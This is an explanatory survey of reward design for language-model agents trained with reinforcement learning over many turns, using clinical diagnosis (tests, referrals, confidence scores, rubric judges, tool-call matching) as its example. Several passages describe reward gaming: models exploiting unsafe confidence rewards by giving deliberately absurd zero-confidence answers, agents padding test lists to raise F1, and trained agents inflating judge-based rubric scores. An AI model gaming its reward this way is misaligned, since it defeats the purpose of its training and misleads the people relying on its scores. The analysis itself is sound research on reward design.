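# Reward design for language-model agents trained over many turns: weighing correct answers, relevant actions and interaction length

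## How an agent is trained over many turns, and where the reward enters

A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions, such as asking a question, running a search, ordering a medical test or calling a piece of software, and use the result to choose its next action. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers usually want the agent to make useful requests along the way and avoid unnecessary steps, as well as reach the right answer. Reward design expresses these goals in the reward, which is the training algorithm's only information about how good an attempt was.

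Medical diagnosis makes a convenient running example, because a wrong answer, a pointless test and a delay each have an obvious cost.

### One patient, turn by turn

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train DiagAgent, a diagnostic agent that can ask a question, order a test or name a disease. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* describes a run like this one. A patient arrives with abdominal pain that has moved to the lower right side, nausea, diarrhoea and no appetite. The agent orders a blood count, which shows high neutrophils (white cells that multiply during infection). It then orders a CT scan, which shows a swollen, fluid-filled appendix, and answers "acute appendicitis".

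Each action, together with the reply it receives, is one turn. The whole interaction, from the opening complaint to the diagnosis or the turn limit, is a rollout. The state is what the agent has in front of it when it acts: the complaint $x$ plus every earlier action $a$ and reply $o$, so that before turn $t$

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.

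The agent never observes the patient's disease, such as an inflamed appendix, only the symptoms and test results that depend on it. This is called partial observability, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) lists it among the things that make agents harder to train than models that solve a mathematics problem in one long answer. Two patients with different diseases can have identical transcripts up to the third turn, so a test can be worth ordering purely because it tells them apart.

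To do this well, an agent must choose the next question, know when to stop, and give the right answer. It can be good at one of these and bad at another. It might order the right scan and misread it, or read every result correctly but order far too many tests. It might also guess appendicitis from the opening complaint and be right most of the time, but miss the patient for whom the scan mattered. Qiu and colleagues say that current models fail at choosing tests, deciding when to stop and deciding when to diagnose. When they trained their own agent on correct diagnosis alone, its accuracy rose sharply but its choice of tests improved little.

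Researchers used reinforcement learning for multi-turn diagnosis well before they used large language models. *Scalable Online Disease Diagnosis via Multi-Model-Fused Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits a 2016 workshop paper by Tang and colleagues with first treating inquiry and diagnosis as a sequence of decisions and training on them in a simulated environment. The symptom checkers that followed used fixed lists. In *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (2019), the state includes a slot for every symptom, holding 1 for present, −1 for absent, −2 for "not sure" and 0 for not yet mentioned. The reinforcement-learning agents in *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (2022) chose each action from a single menu of all symptoms and diseases, with at most 10 exchanges. Such menus grow as diseases are added, so Liao, Liu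 and colleagues (2020), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work between a master policy, several symptom checkers and a disease classifier. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, used one branch of a network for asking and another for diagnosing, and gave the agent an explicit exit action. Language-model agents don't need a menu because they can write questions and test orders as ordinary text. By 2025, Jin, Zeng and colleagues, in *Search-R1*, were training language models to query a search engine repeatedly before answering, and Qiu and colleagues were training them to order tests. According to Zhang, agent rollouts range from 10 to more than 100 turns.

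### Where the replies come from

Real patients cannot answer the agent during training, so they have to be simulated. Qiu and colleagues trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 512 and 5 rollouts per case. If the batch size counts cases, that comes to 512,000 simulated work-ups for one model.

Older simulators mostly looked up answers in the patient's record. *Diaformer* (2021) describes a setup in which the system could learn the value of any symptom in the record and got "not sure" for everything else. This hinders learning, because a sensible question that the original doctor never asked gets the same "not sure" as a silly one.

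Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 114,239 hospital records to simulate the results of tests an agent requests. The simulator receives the patient's background, the true diagnosis, the tests so far and the newly requested test, and it writes a plausible result. The agent is not shown the diagnosis. By automated grading, 96.9% of the generated test sequences were internally consistent, against 88.8% for a much larger general-purpose model prompted to do the same job. The numerical results varied somewhat less than real ones (a normalised variance of 4.65 against 5.31), and the records came from one source weighted towards emergency and intensive care. An agent trained this way gets good at diagnosing simulated patients, but the reward does not measure how far that skill carries over to real ones, which has to be tested separately.

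### One training step

Most of these agents are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward to expect from each point onward, and credits an action when the outcome is better than predicted. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train when only the end of an attempt receives a score. GRPO drops the critic and compares attempts with one another.

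Take the abdominal-pain case. The agent runs it $G$ times from the same opening complaint, and because a language model samples its words, the rollouts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. Multi-turn rollouts cost far more, hence the 5 per patient above. Rollout $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

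Suppose the agent produces two rollouts. In the first, it orders the blood count and the scan, answers "appendicitis" and scores 1. In the second, it immediately answers "gastroenteritis" and scores 0. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update then makes everything the agent wrote in the first rollout more likely and everything it wrote in the second less likely.

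If the scores are instead 1.0 and 0.9, the mean is 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. With two rollouts, the formula preserves only which one scored higher. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the scores but still lose their overall scale, which causes problems once several rewards are summed. The rarer an outcome is within the group, the larger its advantage is in magnitude. If one rollout in five succeeds, it gets +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If four succeed, each gets +0.5 and the one failure gets −2.

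When every rollout for a case scores the same, the advantages are all zero and the case contributes no reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that filter out such groups of rollouts for this reason.

The advantage then enters the update token by token, a token being the word or word-fragment that the model produces at each step. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to the probability it had when the agent wrote it. For each token GRPO increases

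$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where the clip limits $\rho$ to a band around 1. If $A_i$ is positive and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, which stops one lucky rollout from dragging the model too far. The original algorithm also penalises drift away from a frozen reference copy of the model. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which adapts GRPO to multi-turn interaction with a simulator, leaves that penalty out because it brought no significant gain.

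Multi-turn training adds one complication. The CT report is part of the transcript, but the agent did not write it. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a mask, 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for text the search engine returned, and compute the update only where the mask is 1. The mathematics requires this. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the probability of a rollout $\tau$ as a product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the replies do not depend on $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero:

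$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Without the mask, a successful rollout would also train the agent to write CT reports. *Selective Rollout* (2026) warns that updates can spike in size when the environment returns unexpected text. Even with the mask, the environment's replies still affect learning, because the agent conditions every later action on them.

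### Outcome, process and the single number

A reward can depend only on the final answer (an outcome reward) or on the steps taken before it (a process reward). Jin and colleagues used only an outcome reward, which checked whether the answer exactly matched the reference string. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved by 41% over baselines that retrieve documents without this training. An outcome reward alone can therefore teach an agent to search usefully, at least where a wasted query does little harm.

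The limits of an outcome reward show up sooner in clinical diagnosis. Three rollouts might all end in the correct diagnosis, appendicitis, though the agent ordered a blood count and a scan in the first, guessed from the patient's complaint in the second, and ordered nine tests in the third. An outcome reward gives each rollout 1, so the standard deviation of the rewards is zero and the algorithm does not favor any of them. A process reward for relevant tests would separate them, as would a length term, which depends on the number or cost of turns.

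What a reward measures and how finely the algorithm distributes it are separate design choices, and the word "process" can refer to either. In *DeepSeekMath*, process supervision means scoring each reasoning step separately. The algorithm normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onward. But a reward can also depend on the steps and still arrive as a single score at the end. DiagAgent's score for its list of tests works this way, and every token in the rollout shares it.

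However many parts there are, standard GRPO has room for only one $R_i$ per rollout. This is more than a quirk of the formula. Compare a correct diagnosis after nine tests with a wrong one after two. Training has to push one of them up relative to the other, and nobody can say which without an exchange rate between accuracy and tests. At a charge of 0.1 per test and 1 point for a correct answer, the correct rollout scores 0.1 and the wrong one −0.2. Double the charge and they score −0.8 and −0.4, so the agent learns to be quick and wrong. The usual composite reward makes the exchange rates explicit as weights:

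$$R = w_1\, r_{\text{answer}} + w_2\, r_{\text{relevance}} + w_3\, r_{\text{length}}.$$

The practice of combining several rewards is older than language-model agents. Fansi Tchango and colleagues added up weighted rewards for exploring several diseases, confirming the likely ones, ruling out severe ones and getting the final list right.

Each part of the reward also needs a way to be measured. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of reward into models trained on preference data, fixed rules, and language models acting as judges. A rule such as exact string matching is predictable and takes little compute, but it can reject a correct disease name that is worded differently. If the record contains "acute appendicitis" and the agent writes "inflamed appendix", the rule gives no reward. Qiu and colleagues instead use a 72-billion-parameter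 judge model to decide whether two names mean the same disease, and to match test names as well. However, the judge's mistakes then enter the reward. If all five rollouts in a group give a wrong diagnosis and the judge accepts one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +2, the same as if it had been the only correct one.

### Why training usually starts from examples

GRPO can strengthen only behaviour that the agent already produces sometimes. If no rollout in a group reaches the right diagnosis, the outcome reward is zero for every rollout, and so are the advantages. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of training as collapsing when a model cannot produce any correct rollouts.

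In a supervised warm-up, often called a cold start, the model imitates worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. Qiu and colleagues used 1,000 hand-picked cases and computed the loss only on the agent's side of the dialogue. Before any training, their 7-billion-parameter model hardly investigated, averaging 1.97 turns, and got 16.9% of diagnoses right. After the warm-up, it averaged 8.36 turns and got 36.1% right. Reinforcement learning with rewards for both diagnosis and choice of tests then raised accuracy to 61.5% and reduced the average to 5.45 turns.

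More imitation did not substitute for reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the full example set reached 45.3%, and when it was extended to ten passes through the data, performance plateaued after the third. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the static records, which is plausible because a record contains only what one doctor ordered, not what would have happened after a different test. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, since the evaluation used the same simulator that the agent had trained in.

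The warm-up is not always necessary. Wang and colleagues recount how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, skipped it and learned to check its own work from rule-based rewards alone, though its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers restored a supervised stage for DeepSeek-R1. The agent also learns habits from the warm-up examples. If every example goes straight to CT, the agent may never try an ultrasound first, and GRPO cannot reward a choice that never appears in its rollouts.

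## Scoring the final answer

The simplest outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[y \equiv y^*],$$

where $y$ is the agent's answer, $y^*$ is the reference answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two match. Such a score works well if a case has one answer, all mistakes cost about the same, and the agent ought always to answer. Clinical cases often fail all three conditions.

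### Partial credit for several conditions

A patient can have two diseases at once. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on published rare-disease cases. The agent interviews the patient, orders tests, consults specialists and searches the literature, then either names a diagnosis or hands the case to a human. A judge model compares the diseases the agent names with those in the reference. The same disease counts 1, the right disease with a wrong or missing detail such as the subtype counts 0.85, and a mere component such as a complication counts 0.5. If $s$ is the total matched credit, $n$ the number of diseases named and $m$ the number in the reference, the score is

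$$u = \frac{s}{0.30\,n + 0.70\,m}.$$

Suppose the patient has appendicitis and diabetes, so $m = 2$. Naming only appendicitis scores 1/1.7, or 0.59. Naming both, plus one disease the patient does not have, scores 2/2.3, or 0.87. Missing a disease lowers the score more than adding a wrong one.

For training, however, Zhan and colleagues convert this graded score back to a nearly right-or-wrong reward. Scores below 0.85 become 0, and the rest become 1, or 0.5 if disease databases strongly contradict the match. An agent that finds only the appendicitis therefore gets 0, the same as one that finds nothing. An agent that names a patient's single disease alongside one wrong guess also gets 0, because its score is 1/1.3, or 0.77. The threshold discourages listing diseases in the hope that one is right, but it also gives no reward for a half-right answer.

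The resulting credit $d$ is then multiplied by a factor for evidence:

$$R = d\,(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c}),$$

where $c$ is the share of the case's imaging records for which the agent obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1.00 with all of them. This is a gated reward: reports earn nothing unless the diagnosis is right.

After reinforcement learning, accuracy on 2,500 test cases rose from 24.7% to 37.1%. The share of cases diagnosed correctly with at least half of the available test findings rose from 18.8% to 32.5%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 54.2% and 43.2% on these two measures. The ablations vary credit assignment, normalisation and case sampling but keep the reward fixed, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the evidence factor.

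### When some mistakes are worse than others

Sending home a patient with a ruptured appendix is much worse than admitting someone with a stomach bug. A table of utilities can express this. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | 1 | 0 |
| Send home | −10 | 1 |

If the probability of an emergency is $p$, admitting the patient has an average score of $p$, and sending them home has an average score of $(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$. Admitting is therefore better whenever $p$ exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. Replacing the −10 with 0 turns the table into an ordinary right-or-wrong score, under which the agent should admit only when $p$ exceeds 50%. Scoring a missed emergency at −4 instead of −10 raises the threshold from 1/12 to 1/6, so whoever sets the penalty has to justify its size.

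Standard GRPO can cancel this table's extra penalty for missing an emergency. Every rollout in a group concerns the same patient, so for an emergency the only scores are 1 and −10, and normalisation turns them into the same advantages that 1 and 0 would give. Training then pushes the agent towards the 50% threshold again. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the extra penalty.

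### Why guessing beats referring

An agent may also be allowed to refer a case to a human. If it gives appendicitis a 30% chance and nothing else comes close, then under a right-or-wrong score, answering is worth 0.3 on average and referring is worth 0. Answering would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and an abstention like an error.

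A referral scores zero, the lowest score available, so it can never have a positive advantage under GRPO. A single lucky guess in the group gives every referral a negative advantage, which makes referrals less likely.

The direct remedy is to give referral some credit $r$. The agent then does best to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $r$, so a credit of 0.4 makes referral the better choice at 30%. Alternatively, referral can stay at 0 while an error costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering is then worth

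$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points, and the 30% guess is worth −1.8.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. They drew a new $t$ for each training example and stated it in the prompt. The model hardly changed its refusal rate in response to $t$, and refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. Group normalisation may also have contributed, because it removes the effect of the penalty's size in a group that contains only errors and refusals, as it does with the missed emergency.

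Zhan and colleagues instead pay for deferral only on cases they have labelled as beyond the agent's reach. Their main terminal rewards are:

| How the consultation ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 0.10 to 1.00, depending on evidence |
| Wrong diagnosis after some investigation | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis with no investigation | −0.05 |
| Deferral on a case labelled unsolvable | 0.15, rising to 0.45 |
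| Deferral on any other case | −0.05 |
| Corrupted image correctly reported | 0.65 or 0.90 |
| Diagnosis after accepting a corrupted image | −0.10 |
| False report of a corrupted image | −0.10 |

The deferral reward rises over the first third of training. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a case is labelled unsolvable, the expected reward for deferring is 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.07 at the start and 0.25 later. Early on, an attempt is therefore worthwhile even if the agent is unlikely to diagnose the case correctly, which should keep an unskilled agent from learning to give up. Zhan and colleagues also stop the standard deviation in the GRPO formula from falling below 0.125, which prevents normalisation from scaling the small early reward up to full size.

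The reward's weak point is its definition of an unsolvable case, which is one that an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model both failed repeatedly, with and without literature search. If the larger model can solve a case and the agent can't, the agent loses 0.05 for deferring and nothing for a wrong diagnosis after investigating. It is therefore learning to recognise cases labelled unsolvable, which is related to, but different from, knowing its own limits. The accuracy figures don't show whether it learned either, because they count every deferral as zero.

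Rewarding a behaviour did not guarantee more of it. In some cases the environment swapped an image for one of the wrong type or the wrong body part. After reinforcement learning, the agent caught 82.2% of wrong types, down from 92.2%, and 52.6% of wrong body parts, down from 73.3%. False alarms also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that their training cases did too little to separate the two kinds of error. They also caution that each agent encounters different corrupted images, depending on what it orders.

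### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A different approach asks the agent for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues add a penalty called the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[y \equiv y^*] - \big(q - \mathbb{1}[y \equiv y^*]\big)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the best confidence to state is $p$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The agent in the example, which has a 30% chance of being right, expects a reward of 0.09 if it states 0.3 and −0.27 if it states 0.9, so bluffing no longer raises its expected reward.

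If the agent reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the agent should still give its most likely answer, and answering is never worse than a referral worth 0. But a guess with a 30% chance of being right is now labelled 30%, so a hospital can send every answer below its chosen threshold to a doctor. To make the agent itself refer cases below 50%, the designer can set the referral credit to 0.25.

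Wu and colleagues reached the same formula starting from the refusal reward. After their attempts to train on one threshold at a time failed, they averaged a rescaled version of that reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average is exactly correctness minus the Brier score.

Some confidence rewards encourage the agent to be wrong on purpose. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately absurd answer with confidence 0 gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which combinations of correctness and confidence rewards are safe. If a correct answer scores 1 and the Brier penalty has weight $k$, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p - kp(1-p)$. At $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$ that is −0.12, so the absurd answer scores higher, with a reward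 of 0. The combination is safe only for $k \leq 1$. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is also proper, fails too, since an honest answer at $k = 1$ and $p = 0.5$ has an expected reward of −0.19. Tan and colleagues found that models exploited unsafe schemes on some questions in practical datasets, while the safe schemes resisted this.

Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward on questions, after removing the relevant paragraphs from some of them. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.37. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.46 with correctness alone and 0.21 with the combined reward. This is a large improvement, but a gap of 21 points is still too wide for a hospital to rely on the stated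 confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

These experiments cover single answers, but the confidence reward can also encourage agents to order informative tests. For example, an agent might think appendicitis is 70% likely and be able to order a scan that will move that probability to 95% or 55%. Appendicitis remains the best answer either way, so the scan doesn't raise the expected score if answers are marked only right or wrong. Under the confidence reward, the scan raises the expected score from 0.49 to about 0.53 because the agent learns how confident it should be.

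### A rubric for the whole consultation

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) use a much broader score. They trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO on about 57,000 simulated cases, each allowing up to 60 dialogue turns and eight tool calls. Most cases are ordinary telehealth visits. In 5,000, the patient holds back a decisive fact unless the agent asks for it directly, and 2,583 are adversarial, with patients who play down an emergency or try to manipulate the agent. In one case, lisinopril has made a woman's lips swell, but she says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks which one.

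At the end, the agent submits a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and notes. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rates 26 items, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, form six averages $\bar r_k$, and the reward is

$$R = 3\sum_k w_k \bar r_k - R_{\text{penalty}}.$$

| Part | Weight | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 3/9 | Urgency, investigations, treatment, follow-up, safety, overall quality |
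| Diagnosis | 2/9 | Accuracy and ranking of the possible diseases |
| History-taking | 1/9 | Symptoms, medication, social history, exposures |
| Communication | 1/9 | Rapport, gathering information, responding to emotions |
| Documentation | 1/9 | Nine qualities of the clinical note |
| Style | 1/9 | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper close |

The agent loses 2 points from this score for inventing clinical information, 3 for recommending a harmful action, 2 for revealing the internal management plan to the patient, and 1 for any other safety problem. In adversarial cases, it also loses 2 points for missing a critical question and 3 each for missing a red flag (a sign of serious illness), assigning too little urgency, or taking an action that the case forbids. It loses 0.5 for each formatting failure and 0.5 for failing to close the consultation. There is no length penalty below 30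 turns. The penalty is 0.1 at 30 turns and rises linearly to 1.0 at 40.

The diagnosis contributes at most 0.67 of the 3 points. A consultation with the worst rating for diagnosis and perfect ratings elsewhere would score 2.33, while one with a perfect diagnosis and middling ratings elsewhere would score 1.83. A wrong diagnosis should also lower the management rating, because the judge has the correct diagnosis. The total penalty is capped at 3 points, so an agent that has already missed a red flag loses nothing more by recommending a harmful drug.

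On 200 held-out adversarial cases, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.0% to 88.0%. Missed red flags fell from 45.5% of cases to 31.5%, and missed critical questions fell from 65.5% to 43.5%. The model assigned too little urgency about as often as before (4.0% of cases before, 4.5% after), despite the 3-point penalty for doing so. This mistake is so rare that GRPO has few rollouts to learn from, especially as adversarial cases made up only 2% of the training mixture. On ordinary cases, accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

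The median consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns by step 100, so the agent became more thorough while mostly staying in the range where turns are not penalized. Liévin and colleagues report that without the length penalty the agent worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms, but they give no figures for that version. Cancer specialists who reviewed the trained agent noticed that it often asked several questions in one turn. The penalty may not be the cause, even though combining questions would save turns, because the untrained model does it too and the training simulator was told to answer only the first question.

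These results come from the same kind of rubric that the agent trained on, so outside tests are stronger evidence. On AgentClinic, a separate diagnostic benchmark, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one version and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another, though neither gain was statistically significant. Clinicians who compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model produced each one preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of the pairs.

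None of this shows that the weights are good, because Liévin and colleagues did not remove parts of the rubric or try other weights. In their one ablation, they put five high-scoring consultations from training into the untrained model's prompt, which raised its management score from 0.825 to 0.843. The trained agent scored 0.927. Training improved the score more than the examples alone did, but the comparison can't show which parts of the reward were responsible.

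### How often the judge is wrong

Zhan and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 pairs of disease names from a rare-disease database. Its average error was 0.169 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored pairs of subtypes of the same disease especially low, giving them an average credit of 0.085 instead of the rubric's 0.85. To correct this, they looked up both names in three disease databases and raised the credit if the databases supported a match. This cut the average error to 0.017, but it also gave 0.17 to pairs of different diseases from the same small group, which should have received nothing. The test pairs came from one of the three databases, so the check was partly circular.

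A harder test used the 139 pairs on which judge models had disagreed most, with reference labels that at least one physician supported. The lookup barely helped, reducing the error from 0.334 to 0.321, and the judge matched the reference label only 46% of the time. Typical pairs are presumably easier, but rare diseases have many disputed names.

Liévin and colleagues split the rubric among eight separate judge calls, so that a warm tone can't raise the score for a drug dose. They then compared an automated scorer with the clinicians' preferences in the 97 pairs. This scorer used rubrics written for each case, so it was similar to the training judge but not identical. Where clinicians preferred the trained agent, the scorer's median improvement was 0.61 points on a five-point scale. In the 12 pairs where they did not, it was still 0.31. The scorer can distinguish better consultations from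 worse ones, but it overrates the trained agent, probably because the agent trained against similar scoring. The size of this bias is uncertain because the 12 pairs are a small sample.

### Simple scores or rubrics

The case for a simple score is that designers can work out what it rewards, which nobody can do for a score with 26 ratings and eight safety flags. Damani and colleagues changed one term and proved what the best behaviour would be, and Tan and colleagues identified exactly which weights break it.

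But scoring only the diagnosis leaves out much of what matters. Liévin and colleagues describe a man with two brief episodes of lost speech, a likely warning of stroke. The untrained model asked him one compound question, ended the consultation, and wrote a note listing illnesses and medicines he had never mentioned. The rubric deducts 2 points for inventing these details, which a diagnosis score would miss. A diagnosis score is also less verifiable than it sounds, since Zhan and colleagues and the DiagAgent team both needed a judge model to match disease names.

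Rubrics also give GRPO more differences in score to learn from. Gemini 3.5 Flash already diagnosed most ordinary cases correctly, so a right-or-wrong score would leave many groups tied. Ratings for history-taking and management can break those ties. However, a rubric score is easier to inflate, as Liévin and colleagues acknowledge, and good notes can make up for a bad diagnosis. *Doctor-R1* keeps clinical decisions and inquiry skills in separate tiers of its reward, which at least makes that trade-off visible.

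On this evidence, the diagnosis should have its own score, with explicit penalties for errors and deferrals, and a rubric should cover only what has no reference answer. The rubric scores should also be checked regularly against the judgments of clinicians who play no part in training, because a rise in the agent's score can't reveal the judge's bias.

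## Relevance as agreement with a reference list

A relevance reward scores the actions an agent takes before its final answer, to distinguish a careful work-up from a lucky guess. The simplest way to compute one is to compare those actions with a reference list of actions someone has already taken. In medicine, this list usually comes from a patient's record or a published case report, and for software tools it comes from a worked example.

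### Five ways to count a match

Suppose the appendicitis patient's record lists four tests: a blood count, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), a urine test and a CT scan. The agent orders a blood count, a CT scan and a chest X-ray. Let $p$ be the number of different tests the agent ordered, $n$ the number on the list and $u$ the number in both, so here $p = 3$, $n = 4$ and $u = 2$.

Precision is the share of the agent's tests that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent ordered. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Jaccard overlap divides the matches by the number of different tests that occur in either place:

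$$\text{precision} = \frac{u}{p}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{u}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2u}{p+n}, \qquad J = \frac{u}{p+n-u}.$$

In all four, a test counts once however often the agent orders it. Count-aware Jaccard instead uses the number of times each test $x$ occurs, $c_P(x)$ among the agent's orders and $c_G(x)$ on the list:

$$J_{\text{count}} = \frac{\sum_x \min\big(c_P(x), c_G(x)\big)}{\sum_x \max\big(c_P(x), c_G(x)\big)}.$$

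| Tests ordered | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Count-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan only | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blood count, CT scan, chest X-ray | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same, with three blood counts | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All four listed tests and eight others | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Rewarding precision favours an agent that orders one safe test and stops. In *GROOT* (2022), a method for training models to label stretches of text, a reward built from variants of precision and recall similarly favoured a few very confident labels. The same pattern appeared in *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine models on a benchmark of multi-turn diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter medical model had the highest precision (0.59) but the lowest recall (0.36) and the lowest diagnostic accuracy (51%).

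Recall has the opposite fault, since it gives the padded list of twelve tests a perfect score. F1 and Jaccard penalize both missing and extra tests, but they still score the padded list above the single scan that would have been enough. Because $J = F_1/(2-F_1)$, the two measures always rank work-ups of the same patient in the same order, so choosing between them changes only the spacing of the scores.

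How much padding F1 tolerates can be worked out. Suppose the agent has ordered its three tests and is considering a fourth, which has probability $q$ of being on the list. The expected F1 becomes $2(u+q)/(p+n+1)$, which is higher than before whenever

$$q > \frac{u}{p+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

In the example, another test raises the expected F1 score if it has more than a 29% chance of being on the list. The threshold is 25% for Jaccard, 67% for precision and zero for recall. The F1 threshold also drops as the agent does worse. If none of its tests so far is on the list, any further test with some chance of matching raises the expected score, so the agent doing worst has the most reason to order everything. DiagAgent trains on F1, so this applies to it too.

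Repetition is a separate problem. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several diseases at once, removes duplicates before it scores a list of diagnoses. This is harmless for diagnoses, because naming a disease twice doesn't affect the patient, but repeating a blood test requires another needle stick. Only the count-aware measure accounts for this. Precision computed over individual orders would reward repetition, because two extra blood counts would be scored as hits and raise precision from 0.67 to 0.80.

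All five measures also need a program that recognizes when two names refer to the same test. Hsu and colleagues first standardize spelling and abbreviations, then look for known synonyms. They never accept a match on similarity alone, so after retrieving the most similar names from the list, they use a 9-billion-parameter language model to judge whether any of them is equivalent.

### Matching tool calls part by part

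A call to a software tool has more parts than a test name. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score each call at three levels: the tool's name, the names of its parameters, and the values the agent fills in. Let $N$ be the set of tool names in the reference calls and $N'$ the set in the agent's calls. Each reference call $j$ is paired with one of the agent's calls so as to give the highest total. The reference call has parameter names $K_j$, its partner has $K'_j$, and $v_j$ counts the reference parameters for which the agent fills in exactly the right value. Writing $J(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the Jaccard overlap of two sets, the three scores are

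$$m_1 = J(N, N'), \qquad m_2 = \sum_j J(K_j, K'_j), \qquad m_3 = \sum_j v_j.$$

The total is $m = m_1 + m_2 + m_3$. Its largest possible value, $m_{\max}$, is 1 for the tool names, plus 1 for each reference call, plus 1 for each reference parameter. The reward rescales the total to run from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{match}} = 3\left(\frac{2m}{m_{\max}} - 1\right).$$

Correct formatting adds 1 more point.

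Suppose the reference is one call to an imaging tool with three parameters: CT, abdomen, with contrast. The agent calls the right tool but asks for a CT of the chest and leaves out the contrast parameter. It gets 1 for the tool name, 2/3 for the parameter names and 1 for the one correct value, CT. The total is 2.67 out of 5, which rescales to a reward of 0.2. An all-or-nothing match would give it the minimum, the same as a call to the wrong tool.

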